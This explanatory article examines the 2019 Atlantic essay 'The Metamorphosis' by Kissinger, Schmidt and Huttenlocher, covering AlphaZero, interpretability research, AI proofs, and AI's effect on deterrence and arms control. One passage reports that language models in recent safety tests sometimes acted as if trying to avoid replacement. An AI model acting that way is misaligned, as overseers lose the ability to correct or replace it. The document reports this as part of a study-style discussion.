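# "The Metamorphosis": Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's 2019 Essay on Artificial Intelligence

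## What is "The Metamorphosis", and how did it grow out of Kissinger's 2018 essay?

*The Metamorphosis* is an essay of about 2,000 words on artificial intelligence (AI) that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher published in The Atlantic's August 2019 issue. Kissinger, then 96, had been national security adviser and secretary of state to Presidents Nixon and Ford. Schmidt was a former chief executive and chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Huttenlocher had founded Cornell Tech and was dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The introduction describes the AI revolution as "unstoppable", and five parts follow. The essay begins with the chess program AlphaZero, which found ways of playing that people had missed, and then explains how AI differs from older software. A part on strategy is about whether nuclear deterrence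 and arms control can survive AI, and a part on private life discusses talking devices, such as Amazon's Alexa, as companions for children and the old. The last part compares the present with the end of the Middle Ages and lists some actions people might take.

Much of "The Metamorphosis" consists of questions. The authors write that none of them could analyse the coming changes from within his own field, and that they were therefore "framing a more detailed set of questions". They ask about twenty, seven of them on military strategy. The essay also makes many flat assertions, including that nobody can stop the AI revolution, that AI systems struggle to explain their results, and that hardly any principle of nuclear strategy carries over to a world of military AI.

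A person writes the rules for an ordinary computer program, but in machine learning, as Global Security Review's *Kissinger Was Right* explains, the computer gets its rules by analysing data. A programmer typically sets up a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, feeds it examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and has the computer change each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the function may be able to identify tumours in scans, though nobody wrote a rule for tumours.

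When the task is a game, a program can produce the training examples through self-play. It starts with only the rules and plays against itself, badly at first. The training procedure makes the choices that led to wins more likely, and the slightly stronger program plays the next batch of games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained AlphaZero entirely this way. AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that prompted Kissinger's thinking about AI, had also studied records of human games.

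Such training produces a long list of numbers, none of which represents a reason. An engineer can read every number and still not know why the program made a given move. People call this opacity, but they also use the word when a general cannot find out what a rival's system can do because the rival hides it. Better research tools might help the engineer, but the general needs spies, inspectors or a treaty. "The Metamorphosis" moves from one problem to the other without noting the change.

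### A lecture Kissinger tried to avoid

Kissinger first described how he came to take AI seriously in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his solo essay in The Atlantic's June 2018 issue. He was about to skip a session on AI at "a conference on transatlantic issues", but the speaker's opening persuaded him to stay. The speaker described a program that was learning Go, a board game more complex than chess, by playing countless games against itself, and that would soon challenge the world's champions. Kissinger thought of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not understand.

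Schmidt does not appear in that version, but he does in the one Kissinger gave in December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology. Kissinger said he had been trying to avoid the earlier lecture when Schmidt, whom he did not know very well, "stood in the door of the room" and urged him to go back in and listen.

The accounts also disagree about the year. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a November 2021 interview, identifies the conference as Bilderberg, a private annual meeting of European and North American politicians and executives, and gives the year as 2016. Two reports of the columnist Thomas Friedman's interview with Kissinger at MIT in February 2019 give different years for the conference. *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019), in the student newspaper The Tech, gives 2016,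 while Wladawsky-Berger (2019), who was in the audience, gives 2015.

The talk probably took place in 2015. Kissinger's 2018 essay dates it to "three years ago" and some months before AlphaGo beat the best human players. AlphaGo's most famous victory, over Lee Sedol, came in March 2016, and that year's Bilderberg meeting did not open until June. The agendas also fit 2015. The Washington Times (2015) reported that artificial intelligence was the first topic on the published list for the June 2015 meeting in Telfs-Buchen, Austria, and that Kissinger was a guest. The topics that Bilderberg Meetings (2016) announced for Dresden a year later include cyber security and "technological innovation", but not AI.

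Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, is the obvious candidate for the speaker, but the attendance lists don't confirm it. He, Kissinger and Schmidt are all on the Dresden list that Dykes (2016) reprinted in *The List — Bilderberg 2016*, and Hassabis is also on the 2015 list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, a German news site. Before the 2015 meeting, the Guardian guessed that the guests from Google would lead the session on AI, as quoted in Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting*. Bilderberg guests are not allowed to reveal who spoke, and Kissinger did not name the man.

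Kissinger described another starting point to TIME. Schmidt had invited him to speak at Google, where he called the company a threat to civilization. He explained that he did not want one organization to have a monopoly on supplying information, especially one that could adjust what it supplied to what the public found plausible. Schmidt arranged for him to meet the people who worked on the algorithms. This did not remove his fear, but the discussions continued in seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks.

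Huttenlocher seems to have joined late. Kissinger recalled at 98 that he and Schmidt brought Huttenlocher in at the end of the seminar period, because he was "technically so competent", to see how they might write it all down. That is hard to reconcile with "The Metamorphosis", which says all three "have been meeting for three years". Either that phrase is imprecise, or Kissinger was thinking of the later work on their book, *The Age of AI*.

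### The 2018 essay and its critics

*How the Enlightenment Ends* argues that the printing press allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine, and so helped the Age of Reason shape the modern world. Then, a new technology spread ideas that philosophers already had. Kissinger thought the order had since reversed, and that the present age had produced "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He saw the internet as an early sign of this change and was mostly critical of it. In his view, its users retrieve information without putting it in context and avoid the solitude in which convictions form, while political leaders, under pressure from small groups with special grievances, lose the time to think.

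Kissinger argued that AI would go further, because automation deals with means, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives". This led him to three concerns.

One was that AI may produce unintended results, because a machine lacks the context that lets a person understand an instruction. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to talk like a friendly 19-year-old girl, which turned racist and sexist. He added that telling a program to be "ethical" or "reasonable" might not help, because people cannot agree on what those words mean, and whole academic disciplines have grown out of that disagreement.

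He also feared that AI might do exactly what people wanted and change them in the process. Go players had played to learn as well as to win, while the program's only purpose is to win. He asked whether parents wanted children to learn values from "untethered algorithms".

Kissinger worried most that AI would reach its goals without being able to explain them. Every civilization has had a way to make sense of the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, then history, then ideology. He asked what becomes of human consciousness when machines go beyond what any of these can explain, and called this the most difficult yet important question about the coming world.

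The claim about objectives is the weakest point, and Kissinger's own best example contradicts it. A Go program plays to win because its programmers made winning the measure of success. It finds remarkable moves that no one had tried, but it does not choose its goal.

*Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, a reply on Scientific American's blog network, argued that success at chess and Go implies nothing about success in business. The rules of those games never change, whereas supply chains and insurance claims have no complete set of rules, and the rules they do have keep shifting. The reply accused Kissinger of "the so-called conflation error". This was a fair point about what one could infer in 2018, but it is much less reassuring now that language models do a great deal of open-ended work, including programming and research, with no fixed rulebook to practise on. The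 reply also conceded that after a fatal self-driving-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the authorities could get data about the car's operation but no explanation of why it had acted as it did. That lack of explanation was what troubled Kissinger most.

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) objected that "Kissinger is wrong—the Enlightenment has not ended." European powers had used navigation and weaponry to spread Enlightenment thought around the globe. Hui argued that modern technology now does the work of that thought by itself, so its acceleration continues the Enlightenment in other forms. He also asked why an essay on the fate of reason should end by calling on the United States to make AI a national priority, and his answer had much to do with China's rise. Kissinger's title does overstate his case, but Hui's objection doesn't answer the concern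 about unexplained results, because a machine can be a product of the Enlightenment and still give its users conclusions without reasons.

### A commission, but not the one he asked for

At the end of the 2018 essay, Kissinger urged the government to consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision. James Mattis, President Trump's defense secretary, took up the idea that May in a memo asking Trump for a national AI strategy. He sent it shortly after the White House announced its own AI committee on May 10, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, citing the New York Times. Mattis recommended a presidential commission and, quoting Kissinger, said the country should lead in defense and in the broader "transformation of the human condition", as VentureBeat also reported.

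The quotation changed the meaning of Kissinger's words. He had used them to describe what governments were neglecting while they looked into AI's uses for security and intelligence. The memo presented the transformation as one more field for America to lead.

Congress did create a commission that year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and it is tempting to draw a line to it from the essay through the memo. The dates spoil the simple version:

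- Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House bill on March 20, 2018, as ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) records.
- The Senate's version followed on May 9, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018).
- Kissinger's essay was online by May 18, the date of a furious response on the website Boing Boing (2018), which called its ideas "years out of date".
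- Trump signed the commission into law on August 13 as part of the annual defence act. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, named Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

The essay or the memo may have helped the bill along over the summer, but there is no evidence here that either did.

NSCAI also differed from the body Kissinger had described. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed its fifteen commissioners (NSCAI, 2019). Its task, according to its *Final Report*, was to address "the national security and defense needs of the United States", the emphasis Kissinger had complained about.

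Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI. *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* (Doubleday, 2019) reported his selection in January 2019, when he also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* noted that he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet. The biographical note under the 2019 essay lists none of these posts, so readers of the essay's section on strategy would not have learned from it that Schmidt was leading an official US inquiry into the same subject.

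Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were among the well-known people who had warned about AI before Kissinger, as Scientific American's reply pointed out. The same reply observed, with some alarm, that Kissinger brought an audience of policy makers. Schmidt therefore overstated Kissinger's originality at the Nixon Library in March 2025 when he said, according to the Nixon Foundation, that before Kissinger "none of us were talking about" AI's impact on governance, society and identity.

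### What changed between the essays

Kissinger's 2018 essay does not discuss arms control, but he raised the subject in public remarks on AI before it appeared in "The Metamorphosis". At MIT in February 2019, Friedman asked him what would count as success for the new college in ten years. According to Wladawsky-Berger, Kissinger answered in part that he hoped to see concepts for AI comparable to the arms-control ideas he had worked on fifty years before. "We don't have that yet," he said. "The Metamorphosis" devotes a section to deterrence and arms control.

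The description of AI itself changed more sharply. Kissinger's 2018 essay said that AI "establishes its own objectives" and is therefore "inherently unstable". "The Metamorphosis" says that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals", that it performs "well-specified tasks", and that "ascribing anthropomorphic qualities to AI is out of order". It does not acknowledge the reversal. It cites the earlier essay with approval for the point that judgment is passing from people to machines, but omits the claim about objectives. The most likely explanation for the change is that Kissinger now had two co-authors who had worked in computing.

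But they do not quite keep their own rule. They write that AlphaZero "conceived" its moves, and they ask "for what purpose" driverless cars might have learned to inch forward at a traffic light as human drivers do. That is an odd question to ask about a machine without intent. Findings from 2025 and 2026 also complicate the new position, since language models in safety tests sometimes act as though they had aims of their own, such as avoiding replacement, even if those aims come from training rather than an independent will.

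"The Metamorphosis" drops Tay, the Incas and the appeal for a presidential commission. It cuts the long complaint about internet culture to a few phrases about false news and "diminished inquisitiveness". Besides arms control, it adds digital companions, government surveillance and a few tentative remedies, such as keeping people involved when AI reads X-rays. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher say only that they "have discussed many ideas", and they recommend none of them.

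"The Metamorphosis" is also calmer than Kissinger's 2018 essay, which ended with a warning that the country might discover it had "started too late". Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher report "many hopeful trends", admit that they differ in their optimism, and invite other disciplines to join in. Theirs is plainly the better essay on the nature of the machines.

"The Metamorphosis" is more dogmatic than Kissinger's 2018 essay about whether the AI revolution can be stopped. The 2018 essay expressed uncertainty about where events were leading. "The Metamorphosis" calls the revolution "unstoppable" and says that trying to halt it would cede the future to the part of humanity "more courageous in facing the implications of its own inventiveness". This is an argument against stopping alone while others continue, but it doesn't show that governments could never agree to stop or slow down together.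 Kissinger had spent years negotiating limits on nuclear weapons, so he was unusually well placed to consider such an agreement.

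## Does AlphaZero show that AI will change what it means to know something?

Kissinger's 2018 essay used a Go program as its example of a machine whose results nobody could explain. In The Atlantic a year later, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher rebuilt the argument around AlphaZero. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that had only the rules of chess found winning moves that experts thought "counterintuitive, if not simply wrong".
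2. The machine could not tell anyone why the moves were good. AI systems in general, "perhaps inherently", struggle to explain their solutions.
3. People therefore have to work out what the results mean, as the Greeks did with the oracle at Delphi.
4. AI will make "comparable discoveries" in other fields, and nearly all of them "will leave us struggling to understand".
5. People will then know more and more things that nobody has reasoned out, and the Enlightenment's link between knowing and reasoning will loosen.

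"The Metamorphosis" asserts the first four steps but mostly implies the fifth, saying only that the effect of AI "may be the transformation of human reasoning and decision making". It also lists three questions it calls "currently unanswerable": how AlphaZero could invent a new approach to chess so quickly, what "reality" it explored, and whether AI will expand familiar reality in ways nobody can yet imagine.

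The essay's one-sentence comparison with Delphi fits chess badly. The oracle's answers were ambiguous. In Herodotus's story, King Croesus heard that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia, and he learned that the empire was his own only by losing the war. A chess move is clear, and anyone can test it by playing the position out many times, so the only thing missing is the reason for the move.

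"The Metamorphosis" calls the passage from the medieval to the modern period "the most comparable event". As in Kissinger's 2018 essay, reason replaces religion, but here the change begins with the split in the Church rather than the printing press. AI might now unsettle reason as the Reformation unsettled faith. But people have relied on much unexplained knowledge since the Enlightenment. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. They trusted it because it helped patients, and learning from results is as much a part of the Enlightenment as explaining them. If nearly all of AI's discoveries worked without anyone knowing why, the amount of such knowledge would be new.

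Immanuel Kant argued that all human minds organise experience through the same forms, such as space, time and causation. "The Metamorphosis" contrasts this with AI, whose truth is "more contingent and ambiguous" because it changes as the system takes in data. The essay seems to imply that a network has no fixed forms, so it might represent the same world differently if engineers retrained it. This can be tested on AlphaZero, and DeepMind's researchers later ran a similar test.

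### What AlphaZero did

In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published DeepMind's full account of AlphaZero in *Science*, under the title *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The program has two parts, a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then explores lines of play from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good forecasts, and that it has not yet tried much. The share of the search's visits that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, from which the program chooses its move.

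When a practice game ends with result *z*, the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the forecast is wrong, and the second when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's weights small. The network thus learns to predict quickly what the search would find, and the improved network then makes the search better.

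AlphaZero trained for chess in about nine hours and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four. "The Metamorphosis" calls this "a very brief learning period", but much of the speed that puzzled Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher came from computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the practice games and 16 newer ones to train the network. One of the 5,000 working alone would have needed about five years. AlphaZero also needed many more practice games than a human master does, as MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* noted in 2017.

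"The Metamorphosis" was right about AlphaZero's strength. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won more games than it lost when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The statement that AlphaZero "ignored human chess strategies developed over centuries" is only half right. AlphaZero never saw those strategies, but it rediscovered many of them, including the common openings. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's summary for general readers (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), says the program also rediscovered king safety and pawn structure. It quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who with Natasha Regan had studied thousands of the program's games. Sadler said that AlphaZero kept its own pieces active, restricted its opponent's, and gave up pieces early for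 advantages that came much later. So before "The Metamorphosis" appeared, experts could already say a fair amount about why AlphaZero won.

The essay also joins two quotations from "the founder of the company" that come from different occasions. Hassabis used the phrase "chess from another dimension" about AlphaZero at a conference in December 2017, after describing how it had moved its queen into a corner. The line about "the limits of human knowledge" had appeared that October in *AlphaGo Zero*, where Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a program that played Go. They wrote that its training technique was more powerful than that of earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, because human knowledge no longer limited it. Hassabis may have repeated the line when talking about chess, but in October 2017 it compared two ways of training a Go program, and "The Metamorphosis"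 presents it as a conclusion about "sophisticated AI".

### The cars at the traffic light

"The Metamorphosis" gives only one other example of an unexplained discovery, a driverless car that inches forward at a traffic light though nothing in its rules suggests that it should. Kissinger had told the story at MIT in February 2019, saying, "Where do they learn that? That's not in their instructions." MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, corrected him in brackets, noting that either engineers had programmed the cars to do it or the cars had learned it from data on other drivers.

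Engineers had programmed something very similar. *IROS gets earful on Google's self-driving cars* (Owano, 2011) reported a talk by Chris Urmson, the technical lead of Google's project. At a four-way intersection the car gave way according to the rules, but if other drivers didn't, it moved forward a little to show that it intended to go. Urmson said the car could not drive in the real world without programming of that kind. In 2015 Fortune reported that Google was designing its cars to creep at stop signs, and Nelson's *Google is trying to teach its self-driving cars to cut corners* described a "creep" function for use after stopping at an intersection.

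These reports are about intersections and stop signs, so they do not rule out that someone saw a car learn to creep at a traffic light. Machine learning played a growing part in how the cars drove, and Waymo (2023), the company that Google's project became, called it the "backbone" of its driving software. Still, Urmson had given a purpose for inching forward eight years before "The Metamorphosis" asked for one. Schmidt was Google's executive chairman when Urmson gave it. The essay should not have used the example without naming a car and an engineer who was surprised by it.

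### Three replies from 2019

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology at the Center for a New American Security, replied in July 2019 that AlphaZero posed no philosophical riddle. It used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Scharre argued that this method is good at searching through possible actions, so it will naturally find some that people have missed. He also complained that the essay does not clearly distinguish existing systems from possible future ones.

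Scharre's first point addresses how AlphaZero could invent a new approach, but not what makes a particular move good, which is what a grandmaster wants to know. His second point was fair in 2019, when "The Metamorphosis" used a chess program as evidence for a future in which machines "help guide their own evolution." His doubt about that phrase is now much weaker, because OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

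Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* collected objections from fellows of the Walter Bradley Center, which is sceptical of claims about machine intelligence. The computer engineer Eric Holloway argued that AI must follow every chain of decisions to its end to know which is best. With two choices at each step, ten steps give 1,024 possibilities and twenty give more than a million, so each doubling of computing power would add only one step. Programs that check every possibility do face this difficulty, but AlphaZero avoids it because its network's forecast lets the search stop long before the end of the game, and its move probabilities let it ignore most of the branches.

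Jonathan Bartlett, a computer analyst, made the better objection. AlphaZero could improve quickly because a computer can simulate chess completely and so can test the program without human help. Where no such simulation exists, people have to test the results, and an opaque model may have learned noise. "The Metamorphosis" generalizes from chess to "other fields" without addressing which of them have an easy and reliable test, and this is the biggest gap in its argument.

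The Federalist's *Save The Artificial Intelligence Party For When It Actually Becomes Intelligent* called AlphaZero's fame "essentially a hoax", because Google had given the program a far more powerful processor than its opponent, Stockfish, and had limited moves to one minute. Grandmasters had made similar complaints earlier. Sophos News (2017) reported that Hikaru Nakamura had called the first match "dishonest", since Stockfish needs a book of stored openings to play its best, and that Larry Kaufman wanted to see AlphaZero run on a home machine.

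The one-minute limit applied to the earlier match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. "The Metamorphosis" refers to the December 2018 paper, for which DeepMind had changed the conditions.

| | Preprint, December 2017 | Science paper, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
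| Time | One minute a move | Three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, with 1 GB of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship |
| AlphaZero's hardware | Four Google AI chips | Four Google AI chips and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

The critics had a point about the first match, and AlphaZero's share of wins fell from 28% to 15.5% under the new conditions. But it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. The effect of the hardware is harder to judge, because Stockfish cannot use chips like Google's and the two kinds of processor are not directly comparable. The best answer to the hardware objection is the set of games in which AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's time. The Federalist called the result a hoax seven months after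 these figures came out, and it was wrong.

### What the network had learned

Researchers were able to study what AlphaZero explored. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind team and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked for human chess ideas inside the network. They wrote each idea as a function that gives a number for any position, for example 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 if not. They used 116 ideas of their own, along with parts of Stockfish's method of judging positions. For each idea, they trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict its value from the activity in one layer of the network. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and they held some back to test the probes.

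Many of the ideas were in the network, though they were hard to detect early in training. Most became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's implied values for the pieces settled close to the ones that beginners learn. Material mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. Kramnik, who had not seen the other results, described a similar order after studying games between earlier and later versions of the network.

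AlphaZero's choice of first move narrowed during training, while the human choice widened over time. An untrained network gives equal probability to all twenty possible first moves, and by the end of training the spread was equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, the spread grew from the equivalent of barely more than one first move before 1800 to nearly four by the late twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human record contains mostly good players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner.

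They also found some support for the essay's remark about contingent truth. In a well-known position in the Ruy Lopez opening, two training runs ended with a preference of about 90% for one reply, and two others ended with an almost equally strong preference for a different one. The network's preference therefore did depend on chance, though grandmasters consider the two replies equally good.

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Most of the patterns another method found in the later layers had no explanation. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network as well as recognise old ideas in it.

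Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried exactly that. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest direction in the network's internal activity, a vector **v**, that separated the two. If **z**⁺ is the activity at a given step of the chosen line and **z**⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected one, the task is to

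minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ at every step.

Each such vector was a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

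Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the last stage. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

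All four players improved, and their overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With four players and no comparison group, this is encouraging but weak evidence. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have started looking for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study also scored answers by whether they agreed with AlphaZero.

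The players saw examples without an explanation, because the method doesn't produce one in words. People could sometimes work one out afterwards. In one puzzle, the reason was an ordinary chess one, though very well hidden. The grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, drew a black pawn forward, and only then retreated to the same square. The detour looks pointless until White gives up the queen several moves later. White would then be lost if the pawn hadn't moved, but its advance has exposed Black's king, so White stands better.

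"The Metamorphosis" was right that AlphaZero could not teach and that people would have to interpret it. But it was too quick to call its questions "currently" unanswerable. Within six years, researchers had partial answers to the first two.

### Proof without understanding

AI has since made comparable discoveries in mathematics, which has become a better test than chess of whether they would come in other fields. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. Bartlett's objection helps explain why such discoveries came so early in mathematics, where a proof checker can judge a result without a person, much as the rules of chess decide who has won.

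But a proof is much easier to understand than a chess network. It consists of reasons, each following from earlier ones, so a mathematician can read it to learn why the theorem holds. In early November 2026, an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. That counts heavily against the suggestion that AI may be inherently unable to explain its solutions.

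The worry about knowing without reasoning remains, in a narrower form. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because a solution is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. For most of the history of mathematics the proxy worked well, because finding a hard proof required understanding a great deal. Now a theorem can be certain before anyone understands it. A company that wants a benchmark result can stop once the checker accepts the proof, leaving mathematicians to interpret it, much as "The Metamorphosis" predicted.

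## What did the essay predict for war and for private life, and how have the predictions fared?

"The Metamorphosis" illustrates its general claims with one example from national security and one from the home. The security example is deterrence, which means preventing an attack through the threat of retaliation. A nuclear strike is irrational if the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the damage it would do, outweighs anything the attacker could gain. To judge this, a government must roughly estimate what its rival would have left to fire back. Arms-control treaties helped the Cold War superpowers make that estimate because they included ways to verify that each party was keeping the agreement.

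Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher argued in The Atlantic that AI would undermine deterrence and arms control. Deterrence needs rational parties who understand each other's forces, and arms control needs those parties to disclose them. But a state can develop AI weapons and tactics in simulations, where its rivals can't see them. If the rivals' ignorance is an advantage, disclosing the weapons gives it up. States will therefore prefer secrecy, which "could mean absolute insecurity".

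"The Metamorphosis" asserts the preceding points, but its most alarming step is only a question about whether fear of the unknown will make governments more willing to strike first. It also asks, without answering, whether "weapons of unknowable potency" would make war more or less likely.

Rules about weapons software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each. A silo takes months to dig and satellites can photograph it, and an inspector who counts 101 launchers has found a violation. Now suppose they agree that no drone may fire without a person's approval. An inspector can count the drones, but the rule is about their software. After the inspector leaves, an engineer can install a version that fires by itself and copy it to every drone overnight. Letting the inspector read the code might also show the rival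 how the drones recognise targets and how to fool them.

But secrecy doesn't necessarily lead to general opacity. A state can't deter an attack with a weapon its rivals don't know about, so it has to reveal something. Nuclear strategy has also long depended on some hiding. Missile submarines deter because a rival knows they exist and roughly what they carry, but can't find them.

The essay offers one concrete safeguard, the ability to disconnect an AI system from the network it operates on. This would help if an intruder had taken over the system or if it were spreading errors to other systems. It would do little to stop a drone that carries its software on board, and nothing to stop a rival's system. A commander might also hesitate to disconnect a defence system during a crisis, when its mistakes would matter most.

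### Which weapons?

In his July 2019 reply, Scharre objected that the measurement problem comes from software in general. Two fighter aircraft can look identical in a satellite photograph and perform very differently because of the code in their radars, and governments had dealt with this problem for decades before machine learning. Machine learning does make it worse in one respect. Even the state that trained a system may not know how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, so a rival could not learn this even from full disclosure.

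Scharre also suggested that AI might make states more transparent by helping intelligence agencies interpret what they collect. That is plausible, but transparency isn't always reassuring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are hiding. A government that expected to lose its submarines would have a new reason to use them early.

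His other complaint was that the essay never defines "weapons of unknowable potency". Ulrike Franke, who studies military technology at the European Council on Foreign Relations, likewise objected that it specifies no weapon, although drone swarms, cyber tools and surveillance systems differ. Both are right, and the differences affect the essay's argument, which fits cyber tools well but the other two less well. A cyber tool may stop working once the victim knows which flaw it uses, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it secret. A swarm needs factories and test ranges, which are harder to hide. A surveillance system destroys nothing by itself, though it may find targets for weapons that do.

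### Looking for something to count

Kissinger and Schmidt were more specific at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021. Kissinger said that nuclear technology had been "large and could be counted". He traced the concepts behind arms control to seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech and complained, as he had in 2019, that AI had no equivalent concepts. He also said that a government that warns a rival about a danger may teach the rival about something it hasn't yet developed.

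Schmidt's main worry was automatic systems that launch on warning. In a cyberwar, people might have no time to decide, and a computer might start a war by mistake. He wanted diplomats to discuss this before a disaster, whereas the nuclear doctrines came after Hiroshima. Launch decisions were a better starting point than the essay's, because a rule about who decides to launch doesn't require anyone to list secret capabilities.

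Six weeks before his death in November 2023, Kissinger returned to the subject in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They observed that the superpowers had accepted limits where each could verify what the other was doing. AI is harder to observe, private companies lead its development, and it moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They urged President Biden and President Xi to talk privately about the risks, with advice from a group of American and Chinese scientists. In the longer run they wanted an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, but Kissinger and Allison don't specify what AI inspectors would track.

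Computer chips are the obvious candidate, since the most capable systems need very large numbers of them and few companies can make them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council had arms control partly in mind when the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. They hoped to slow China's work on AI weapons and gain time to agree on rules. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubted that Washington could win Beijing's help with a joint system while enforcing controls aimed at China.

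Chips also have too many civilian uses for a simple ban to work. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) judged a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible for much the same reason. Lamberth and Scharre still proposed steps, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that governments could take now to improve the chances of later agreements.

### Schmidt's answer: deterrence by sabotage

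Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a new form of deterrence concerning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system could dominate its rivals if it kept control and endanger everybody if it didn't, so its rivals would have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

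They would also have the means. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

- spying on developers' messages and devices
- secretly corrupting a training run, so that the finished system disappoints
- openly attacking a data centre or its power supply with cyber weapons
- striking the data centre with missiles
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

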